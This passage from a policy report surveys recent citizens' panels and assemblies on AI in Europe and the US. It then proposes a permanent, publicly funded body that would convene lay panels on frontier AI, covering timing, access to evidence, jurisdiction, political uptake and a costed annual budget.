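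Nobody had promised the panel an answer. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organizers, told Wetherall-Grujić that it would be "an amazing success" if the findings were taken into account in the EU's strategic agenda on AI or if a later presidency held its own assembly. There is no known formal reply from the EU institutions. The panel resembles World Wide Views in this respect.

### Panels on public services

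Other public bodies have chosen narrower subjects. The Norwegian Board of Technology, one of the assessment offices that have lasted, ran a workshop on AI in public services. The workshop report dates from June 2025, according to EPTA's *Citizen Workshop* (2025). The board's staff wrote three stories about services that do not yet exist: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personal AI psychologist, and a system that predicts which young people will need help. Citizens discussed the stories in five groups, each moderated by a staff member, and filled in a survey.

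The citizens were broadly positive about AI. Their advice to the authorities, which the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* lists in full, includes starting where the consequences are small, being cautious with predictions about people, and using the time that AI frees up to improve services. They accepted that AI could supplement professionals but thought it could not always replace them. The advice is sensible but rather general. The citizens were reacting to the staff's stories, so they had less control over the agenda than a Danish lay panel has.

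The parliament of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia convened a citizens' panel on how digital technology and AI can support a self-determined life in old age, including for people who are ill or need care. The CDU, SPD, Greens and FDP proposed the topic, and parliament approved it in December 2025. The panel met on eight days between 17 April and 23 June 2026. The organizers had invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over, and selected members to match the population in age, gender, origin, education and size of community.

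One member was Eva Dalyan, a 43-year-old carer for people with dementia, who at first thought the invitation was a joke. Someone in her job knows a good deal about what a machine could and could not do in a nursing home, the kind of practical knowledge the *folkelig* tradition expected laypeople to have.

The German panel has the strongest formal link to decision-makers of any of these exercises. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, parliament agreed in advance to debate the recommendations with all its members and then send them to the relevant committee. Parliament did not promise to adopt them, but this commitment is still more than the Folketing ever promised a Danish panel. However, the panel was asked how AI can help, so if it wanted less technology in care, it would first have had to challenge the question.

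Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked an assembly of residents how the county should use AI. It did so after a local radio station reported that some of the state's local governments were using AI without clear policies. Each resident spent at least 25 hours on the work, for a total of more than 1,000 hours. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as how AI could make services more efficient. Of more than 50 proposed recommendations, they approved 35 with strong consensus. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* calls Snohomish the largest jurisdiction in the United States to have held such an assembly. New America, a think tank, is not neutral, since it held the event that presented the assembly as a model. County officials showed interest by speaking at that event in November 2026, but it is too early to say how many of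 the recommendations the county will follow.

A Swiss citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025 had a wider subject but a weaker connection to government. The AI centre of EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organized it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the citizens' proposals with a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. The survey can measure how common an opinion is, which a small panel cannot do. But a university cannot carry out the proposals, and EUROPTA's findings suggest that such a panel will get little response.

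| Panel | Convener | Subject | Citizens | Output | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | The Belgian EU presidency | AI and society in general | 60 | Conclusions for European policymakers | None promised |
| Norway, 2025 | The Norwegian Board of Technology | Three imagined public services | 26 | Eight pieces of advice | None promised |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Two universities | AI in general | 40 | 20 proposals | None promised |
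| Denmark, 2026 | Democracy X and CAISA | An AI assistant for public services | Not stated | Values and principles, due by the end of 2026 | Possible use by the authorities building the assistant |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 | The state parliament | AI in old age and care | 80 | Recommendations to parliament | A debate with all members, then committee work |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | The county | The county's own use of AI | 40 | 35 recommendations | A decision by the county |

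Four of the six panels examined public services and two examined AI in general. None focused on frontier AI, though some of the services may run on frontier models, and the Belgian panel's themes of defence and Europe's place in the world are closely related. No panel was asked to judge how companies should develop the most capable models, what tests those models should pass, or whether anyone should slow their development.

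The choice of subject is understandable because these panels have someone to advise. A county can change its own rules on AI, and a state parliament can decide what care to pay for. Decisions about frontier models lie mostly with a few companies and the governments that might regulate them, so conveners who want a subject they can act on will tend to avoid frontier AI.

### Ireland's proposed assembly

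Ireland has held several citizens' assemblies on national questions since 2016. In December 2025, its parliament's committee on AI recommended another on AI, digitalization and technology, to allow public dialogue and democratic input on policy and ethics. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists this among 85 recommendations, which also include a permanent committee on AI and a national register of AI risks.

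The Dáil, the lower house, debated the report on 26 February 2026. The committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, wanted all sectors of society to discuss the benefits and the pitfalls. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, spoke next and described the government's plans, including a national AI office with a start-up budget of €1.5 million. The office would hold forums with "representative groups from society". Her opening speech, printed in Oireachtas (2026), did not mention the assembly. Later, Darren O'Rourke, an opposition member, backed the assembly and said the discussion had to move beyond "the echo chambers of experts" and into every living room.

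In her speech, Smyth also said she was disappointed that Microsoft and OpenAI had not attended a committee hearing that week and that X had not replied to its invitation. Google did send a representative. A citizens' assembly would probably have the same difficulty getting companies to attend, and their absence would matter more there because lay panels learn by questioning people with inside knowledge of the technology. With frontier AI, many of those people work for the companies.

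The committee repeated its call in a second report on 9 June. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that earlier assemblies had created momentum for action on difficult questions. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he cited an IMF estimate that AI could affect up to 40 percent of Irish jobs, and a youth council's finding that children as young as 13 worried about their prospects.

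The government preferred to talk to organized groups. A week after the second report, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, told the Dáil that he had proposed a forum with trade unions and employers on AI in the workplace (Oireachtas, 2026). In October he planned to set up and chair a Cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). The next day he announced the workplace forum and urged critics of AI to focus on the positives (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026).

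Such a forum can be useful, particularly on redundancies, but its members already have positions to defend. It also covers only work, while the committee wanted citizens to consider the technology as a whole.

The two houses of parliament, not the government, formally decide whether to hold an assembly. They set one up by resolution, and it then works independently of government, as Martin explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). February's motion only asked the Dáil to take note of the committee's report. A resolution would need a majority, which in practice means the support of the governing parties. Byrne and Geoghegan both belong to those parties, yet Geoghegan was still making the proposal by 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026).

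Support within the committee may also be more fragile than its two agreed reports suggest. In February, Sinéad Gibney, an opposition member, said it was the most divisive of her three committees, with the government side stressing enterprise and the opposition stressing risk. She was pleasantly surprised that they had agreed on the first report. In October, Brennan (2026), in *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, described a dispute over the third report.

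### A Dutch council of experts

Dutch politicians and academics have asked for a different kind of body. On 29 September 2025, two members of the lower house argued in Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, that the government had a blind spot on AI. They asked it to set up a council of independent experts to warn it sooner about trends, opportunities and risks.

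In January 2026 more than fifty professors and other experts petitioned Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks on a new coalition, to include the council in the coalition agreement. They reminded her that the lower house had already adopted motions for one. VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) describes their plan. The council would have a mandate set by law and would advise on legislation and policy without needing a request. Its members would come from education, academia and civil society. Companies could contribute knowledge but would have no seats.

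These rules would protect the council from the companies it has to judge, but the plan gives ordinary citizens no part in the council's work. It lists "democratic oversight" as a value the council should protect, not as a way for the council to reach its conclusions. The Dutch council would probably resemble the expert office that Bertel Haarder wanted for Denmark in 1988.

The demand arose in the Netherlands even though the country already has the Rathenau Institute. The petitioners thought the country lacked a central advisory structure for AI, and they wanted to prevent further fragmentation among its advisers. Unlike the Rathenau Institute, the new council would have a specific duty to advise on AI laws. So an established assessment office, even one with a broad remit, may not satisfy politicians and experts who want prompt advice on AI.

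### What the assessment offices study

The surviving offices have not neglected AI. EPTA lists several recent projects and briefings by its members:

| Country | Subject |
|---|---|
| Germany | The potential and risks of AI agents |
| Germany | AI and biology, including security risks and the proliferation of bioweapons |
| United States | AI for cybersecurity |
| Japan | AI for science |
| United Kingdom | The effects of screens and AI on children and young people |

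The first two subjects, agents and biology, are the closest to frontier AI. AI agents carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human help, and their usefulness depends heavily on how capable the underlying model is. In biology, the concern is that AI could help someone design or make a biological weapon. Both subjects raise technical questions that an expert study can handle well, such as what a system can do and which safeguards work.

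They also raise questions on which experts have no special authority, such as how much independence people should give to an agent acting in their name, or how much useful biological research a society should give up to make a rare disaster less likely. EPTA mentions no citizen involvement in any of these projects, and the German office, TAB, generally does little work with citizens. The two members that did involve citizens, the Norwegian Board and Democracy X, asked them about public services.

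This division of labour makes some sense, since people know what it is like to deal with a public office and most have never tested a frontier model. But the Danish Board never treated a lack of prior knowledge as a reason to leave a subject to experts. Most members of its panels on the human genome and gene therapy probably knew little about genetics before they started.

### Proposals for panels on frontier AI

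So far, citizen deliberation on frontier AI exists mainly as a proposal. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly on how fast the technology should advance, a question existing panels have not addressed. The assembly's members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Independence from governments would help prevent the kind of management seen in France in 1998, but it would also leave the assembly without a convener obliged to respond to it.

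Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that several research and advocacy groups support, is trying to build such a connection. It aims to have global deliberation and local community assemblies feed into international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next round of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, and by September it was designing a toolkit for the local assemblies. The experience of World Wide Views suggests that diplomats may find it easier to welcome such a track than to act on it.

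National proposals are more clearly addressed to particular governments. A meeting of stakeholders in Edinburgh in March 2026 led to a report with recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments, and the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* presents a citizens' assembly as key to giving the public a voice. As in Ireland, the proponents need a government or parliament to convene the assembly and consider its conclusions.

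## Could a permanent body of this kind assess frontier AI?

Landemore's global assembly would discuss frontier AI, but no government or parliament would have to answer it. A more modest arrangement, modelled on the Danish Board, would be a permanent, publicly funded body that convenes lay panels on frontier AI and reports to a national parliament. It could give advice but could not approve or ban a model. No panel has yet focused on frontier AI, so this idea can only be judged by inference from the Danish record and from standing citizens' bodies that deal with other subjects.

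Companies may release models faster than a panel can meet, and may keep the best evidence to themselves. The parliament may have no power over the developer or may ignore the report, and a later budget may end the grant. East Belgium and Paris have tried to solve some of these problems.

### Standing citizens' bodies in East Belgium and Paris

East Belgium is Belgium's German-speaking region, with about 77,000 inhabitants and a parliament that makes law on subjects such as health and education. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to set up a permanent citizens' council. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes how it works. The council's 24 members are drawn by lot from earlier panels. They choose a topic, write the question and convene a new panel of 25 to 50 citizens to answer it. A panel that cannot reach consensus decides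 by a four-fifths majority and attaches minority opinions to its report.

The panel presents its report to a parliamentary committee at a public meeting. The committee and the responsible minister do not have to adopt any of the recommendations, but they must reply to each one and give reasons for any they reject. They discuss the reply with the panel at a second meeting and report on progress at a third, a year later. Clarenne, in *The German-language citizens’ dialogue from a legal perspective*, notes that the panels have no decision-making power but do have new procedural rights in parliament.

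Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits the panels with several changes, including easier access to low-income housing and a ban on smartphones in schools. A panel proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and the total ban took effect in 2025. Other governments restricted phones in schools around the same time without asking a panel, so East Belgium might have acted anyway. Still, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight standing schemes in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, a study for Luxembourg's parliament, and judged East Belgium's the most successful in its concrete effects.

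*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's early recommendations were often too vague to turn into law, or asked for things that already existed. Parliament had planned one to three panels a year, but following up several reports at once overloaded the staff and the council, so it now plans about one. Parliament's bureau, which includes all the political groups, also gained the right to propose topics. Pesch, a reporter for the regional broadcaster, adds that the council may choose from three proposals. Letting politicians propose topics gives them a reason to want the answer, but also more control over the agenda than the Danish Act gave them.

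Paris set up a permanent assembly in October 2021. FIDE, the organization that proposed the design, calls it an extended version of the East Belgian model. Mehr Demokratie's *Paris* reports that 100 residents chosen by lot serve for about a year before others replace them. They can put questions to the city council and submit proposals. According to *Standing citizens' assembly in Paris*, they can also set the topics of the city's participatory budget and draft local laws, which the council debates and votes on.

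In July 2024 the council adopted a text on homelessness from the assembly. Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, writes that no major political body had previously enacted a text drafted by a citizens' assembly. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes how the citizens went through the text with the city, asking what was possible and when, until 43 recommendations had become 20. Some were merged, so the citizens did not necessarily give up 23 ideas. A Danish panel withdrew to write its report, which protected its independence, whereas the Parisian procedure gives up some of that independence for a better chance of adoption.

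The city also promised members a "right to follow up" their proposals (Ville de Paris, 2025). A companion report (Ville de Paris, 2025) marks measures as done, under way or not done. One proposal concerned garden streets, which were already city policy. The city had planted trees and other greenery in more than 300 streets and squares since 2020, and it made several projects more ambitious after the assembly's request.

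### A body that commissions dialogue

A public body could also pay others to hold the panels. In 2024 the British organization Connected by Data published a paper on ways to organize global citizen deliberation on AI. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, summarizes its five options:

- Regional panels meet before a summit or a scientific report and feed their views into it.
- A global assembly, chosen by lot, works alongside assemblies that communities organize themselves.
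- A network of partners holds local dialogues within a common framework and combines the results.
- Digital platforms gather views from large numbers of people.
- An expert group receives money to commission deliberation from citizens' bodies that already exist.

Connected by Data has since worked on this internationally. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists it among the organizations behind the July 2026 white paper on a citizens' track.

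The fifth option is the most useful for a national body. Davies gives the example of a standing assembly on climate change, which could examine the environmental impact of AI if the expert group supplied money and expertise. The group would not need to recruit citizens or build a link to politicians from scratch. The Danish Board did something similar when it funded local debates run by adult education associations.

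Commissioning has drawbacks too. Experts would choose the topics, whereas Danish lay panels wrote their own questions. The choice of whom to pay can also provoke politicians, as it did in 1988 when a minister attacked the Board's grant to NOAH.

| | East Belgium | Paris | Commissioning body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic | A council of 24 former panel members, partly from parliament's proposals | The assembly | An expert group |
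| Who deliberates | A new panel for each topic | The same 100 residents for about a year | Citizens' bodies that already exist |
| What politicians must do | Answer each recommendation and justify refusals | Debate and vote on a draft law | Whatever they have promised the body that deliberates |

For frontier AI, a new panel for each topic seems better than a single assembly for the year. Each topic needs a good deal of preparation, and members of a single assembly would have to start again every time. A permanent body could hold its own panels on the main questions and commission others to run local debates. It would still have to address each of the five problems.

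### Timing

A Danish panel met over about three months, after at least six months of preparation. A developer that released a new model every two weeks would release at least 13 before the citizens first met. Even if releases were much less frequent, a panel that assessed a single model could easily report on one that its developer had already replaced.

Some questions outlast any one model:

- Must a developer prove that a model is safe enough, or must a regulator prove that it is not?
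- What may an AI agent do in someone's name without asking first?
- How far may safeguards against biological weapons get in the way of ordinary research?
- Should anyone slow the development of more capable models, and what would justify it?

The Danish panel of 1999 wanted regulators to be as competent as manufacturers, and this advice did not depend on any particular crop.

But new capabilities also change which questions matter. A panel that met before AI agents were common might have spent its weekends discussing chatbots that invent facts. It might also have recommended that a person approve every action an agent takes, which is impractical once an agent takes thousands of actions a day. Broad questions do not remove this problem, and very broad ones produce the kind of vague advice that East Belgium's parliament could not use.

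A partial solution is for citizens to give conditional advice. They could say what a developer should have to show if a model has a certain capability, and leave experts to determine whether a given model has it. A new release would then change which part of the advice applied, but the report would still be useful. This depends on people's views of acceptable risk changing more slowly than the models, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it on frontier AI.

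The body should therefore call each panel back for a weekend about a year later to see whether new evidence has changed its conclusions. The body also needs a way to respond to surprises. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks decision-making from level 0, where an authority decides alone, to level 5, where citizens also control when and how to use democratic procedures. At level 4, the authority commits in advance to start a procedure when a certain condition arises, such as a model being about to be deployed.

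If one company released a model every two weeks, that condition would keep a lay panel permanently in session. A rarer condition would work better, such as official testers finding for the first time that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. Ovadya and colleagues also make the citizens' decision binding at level 4, but an advisory body could adopt the automatic start without the binding decision.

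### Information

The Board usually found experts willing to argue in front of a lay panel, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build the models. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that "a handful of private firms" hold the expertise and that governments and the public lack the tools to take part meaningfully.

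A company can refuse to attend, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when the Irish parliament's committee invited them. It could do more damage by attending and presenting only its favourable test results. The citizens might then approve of something they would have rejected with the full evidence, and the company could cite their approval. In that case it would have been better not to hold a panel.

Citizens do not need every internal document, however. The 2003 panel could not check the economists' calculations, but it noticed that the economists disagreed about the discount rate and asked for a common one. Academics, government testers and former employees can describe how companies test their models and where the tests fall short. A panel can also draw conclusions from a refusal, for example by deciding not to give the benefit of the doubt to a developer that will not show its safety tests.

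This works for gaps in the evidence that outsiders know about. But if only the company knows that a model failed a test, no outsider can tell the panel to ask about it, and a lay panel has neither the technical skill nor the legal power to search the company's records.

The body should therefore work beside a public institute that can test models before or soon after their release. Before each panel, the institute would publish what it had tested, what it had found and what the companies had declined to provide. Some details, such as how a model helps with a dangerous experiment, would have to stay secret. Citizens could not check these details themselves, so at least one independent scientist should see the same material as the institute and tell the panel whether the institute's published account is fair.

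Companies should appear as witnesses but have no seat on the planning group. The Dutch petitioners proposed a similar rule for their AI council. The panel should also hear from people who disagree about how dangerous the models are. In a country with no institute able to test frontier models, a lay panel would do better to study how people use AI than how companies develop it.

### Jurisdiction

Most companies that build frontier models are in the United States or China. A panel in Copenhagen can advise the Folketing, but the Folketing cannot tell a company in California which models to train. Denmark had the same problem in 1998, when it asked for a European moratorium on genetically modified crops and got no support. This lack of authority is close to a decisive objection to a small country's panel assessing the largest decision about frontier AI, which is whether to build a more capable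 model at all.

A global assembly would not avoid this problem. DemocracyNext objects that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level, and prefers local and regional assemblies together with citizens' assemblies on EU policy.

The companies could also convene panels themselves, since they have the evidence and can act on the advice directly. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans which principles an AI system should follow, and later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. Most lay panels have a less direct effect. But DemocracyNext points out that the labs still choose the questions in such exercises and do not have to follow the answers. A company is unlikely to ask citizens whether it should stop developing frontier AI.

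A national parliament can still decide which AI systems public services buy, who pays when an AI agent causes harm, and how schools and the police may use the technology. It can also press its government to take a position in EU negotiations. Companies sometimes respond to a panel even when no law requires it. In Australia, Monsanto responded to one by changing how it communicated, but it did not change what it sold.

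The objection is much weaker in the United States, where Congress could regulate the leading developers, so a body there would have a stronger claim to assess frontier AI itself. But it would depend on Congress, which has not funded the Office of Technology Assessment since 1995.

In East Belgium, the citizens' council normally chooses subjects within the region's powers, but the parliament's bureau may permit others. Niessen and Reuchamps explain that a topic outside those powers leads to a debate of principle or vision instead of immediate measures. A panel on frontier AI could use the same distinction. Before the citizens start, the body should tell them which parts of the question their own parliament can decide and which depend on the EU or another country. They could then address each recommendation to someone able to carry it out.

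Bodies in several countries could put the same question to their panels at about the same time when a matter needs a European decision. World Wide Views did this on a larger scale, but its citizens chose from a set list of answers. Small panels that heard their own experts could give governments the reasons behind a shared position. Each panel would still report to a parliament that could instruct or question a minister.

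### Uptake

Danish politicians could choose whether to respond to lay panels. A law like East Belgium's would have required the environment minister in 1999 to reply to each recommendation on genetically modified foods, instead of quoting only the parts that suited him. He might have reached the same decision, but he would have found it harder to ignore the rest of the report.

Brussels has a similar procedure for its citizens' assembly on climate. El Herfi and colleagues report that ministers must respond within three months and again within twelve. Ten assembly members, chosen by lot, monitor what the government does in that period and meet the ministers twice.

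Even so, a duty to reply can produce polite replies and no action. The French president made a strong commitment to the citizens' convention on climate, yet most of its proposals failed. El Herfi and colleagues acknowledge that the practical impact of such bodies is often limited or hard to assess, despite increasingly formal follow-up. Few of Brussels' climate measures have come into force.

East Belgium's better record may also owe a lot to its small size. Most of its politicians have another job and regularly meet the people they represent, so they can hardly avoid disappointed panel members. A minister in a larger country could sign a refusal written by officials and forget about it. A panel on frontier AI would also face wealthy companies with strong reason to lobby against its recommendations.

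Only giving citizens the power to decide would prevent this, and the body would then no longer be advisory. A written refusal is still useful because journalists and opposition parties can question it, and the next panel can see which argument failed to persuade.

The law that creates the body should therefore require a public reply to every recommendation within three months and a progress report after a year. Some panel members should attend the discussions of both. The staff should tell the citizens early what existing law covers, so they don't recommend rules that already exist. The panel should keep control of the wording, because officials who help draft a recommendation can weaken it.

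A duty to reply works best if parliament still has something to decide. EUROPTA found that panels did better when politicians and interest groups had not yet taken firm positions. Parliament's committees should therefore be able to suggest topics, as East Belgium's bureau can, but former panel members should make the final choice. If parliament chose every topic, the most awkward questions about frontier AI might never reach a panel.

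### Money

The Danish Board lost its grant because a majority could remove it in an annual budget. A new body could have a multi-year grant and a legal duty to hold panels. Velghe and colleagues credit East Belgium's decree, which makes the panels mandatory, with securing the system beyond the next elections. They are less confident about the schemes in Brussels and Wallonia.

However, no parliament can fully bind the next one. The Folketing repealed the Act of 1995 within seven months of the parties' agreement, and Congress stopped funding OTA but left its law in place. Brussels created its climate assembly by law in March 2024, and El Herfi and colleagues already consider its future uncertain after that year's regional elections. East Belgium's decree may have lasted because every party voted for it rather than because of its legal status. A law also shouldn't preserve a body whose work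 nobody finds useful.

A longer grant would at least change how politicians could close the body. In 2011, the parties agreed to close the Danish Board before the consultation began. If the new body had a four-year grant like TA-SWISS's, a government that wanted to close it early would have to reopen an agreement in public. If the body had supporters, they would then have some time to respond.

The body should also have an independent evaluation in the third year, before parliament decides whether to renew the grant. The Board asked for an evaluation twice and never got one. A host such as the parliament or a science academy could save the body money by providing office space and administration. Having a host might also make the body a less obvious target for cuts, but this is a weaker reason because the evidence comes from only nine technology assessment offices.

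AI companies should not fund any of the body's work. A body that depends on commissions, as the Foundation does, studies what its customers want to know, and on frontier AI the customers with the most money would be the companies being assessed.

### An example year

Suppose a medium-sized European country has had such a body running for at least a year. The body has six staff: a director, a project manager for each of two panels, and one person each for evidence, parliamentary follow-up and local debates. A council of 24 former panel members chooses the following year's topics each April, which leaves at least eight months to prepare the first panel.

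| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| January–March | A panel of 16 considers what a developer should have to show before offering a more capable model in the country. |
| April | Local debates on the same question begin, and the council chooses next year's topics. |
| May | Last year's panel on AI and biology returns for a weekend to review its advice. |
| By the end of June | Parliament replies to the first panel. |
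| September–November | A second panel of 16 considers what AI agents may do without asking, and who pays if they cause harm. |
| By the end of February | Parliament replies to the second panel. |
| At any time | A short panel of former members meets if official testers report a dangerous new capability. |

The first topic depends partly on EU law, but parliament can decide much of the second itself. Two full panels a year is as many as the Danish Board managed and about twice what East Belgium now attempts. That is why the example includes one person who works only on follow-up.

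There is no precise price for a full panel. Hendriks's 2005 range of $70,000 to $200,000 becomes about $118,000 to $336,000 after 21 years of inflation at 2.5 percent. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, that is roughly €102,000 to €292,000, with a midpoint close to €200,000. As a rough check, El Herfi and colleagues cite an estimate of €150,000 for one of Brussels' deliberative committees, which meet for four or five days, compared with eight for a full panel. The estimate comes from opposition parties, who had no reason to understate it.

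The other assumptions are simpler:

- Each post costs €90,000 a year. This is a stand-in, equal to the basic annual cost of East Belgium's whole system.
- The review weekend takes two of a full panel's eight days, so it costs a quarter as much.
- The short panel costs €30,000, the most that the Austrian region of Vorarlberg pays for a citizens' council of about a day and a half.
- Council members meet ten times a year for €128 a meeting, East Belgium's rate in 2019 for meetings of more than four hours.
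- Local debates take a third of the total budget, the share that the notes to Denmark's 1995 bill set aside for public education.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 × €90,000 | €540,000 |
| Full panels | 2 × €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Review weekend | 2/8 × €200,000 | €50,000 |
| Short panel | 1 × €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Citizens' council | 24 × 10 × €128 | €31,000 |
| Subtotal | | €1,051,000 |
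| Local debates | Half the subtotal, which makes a third of the total | €526,000 |
| **Total** | | **€1,577,000** |

The total falls to about €1.2 million with the lowest prices for all three kinds of panel, including €10,000 for the short one, and rises to about €1.9 million with the highest. Most of the money goes on staff and local debates. Paying 16 citizens for eight days costs only about €16,400 at the East Belgian rate, so cutting their allowance would save very little.

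The Danish Board's last full grant, in 2011, was 10.5 million kroner, or about €1.4 million. If inflation averaged 2 percent a year, that would be about €1.9 million in 2026, so the example body would cost roughly a fifth less than the Board did. France spent €4.2 million on a single citizens' convention on the end of life, which would fund the example body for more than two and a half years.

The budget does not include testing frontier models. A country that already has a testing institute would need to pay only for explaining the institute's findings to citizens. A country without one would have to create one, rely on another government's tests, or restrict its panels to questions that don't require testing.
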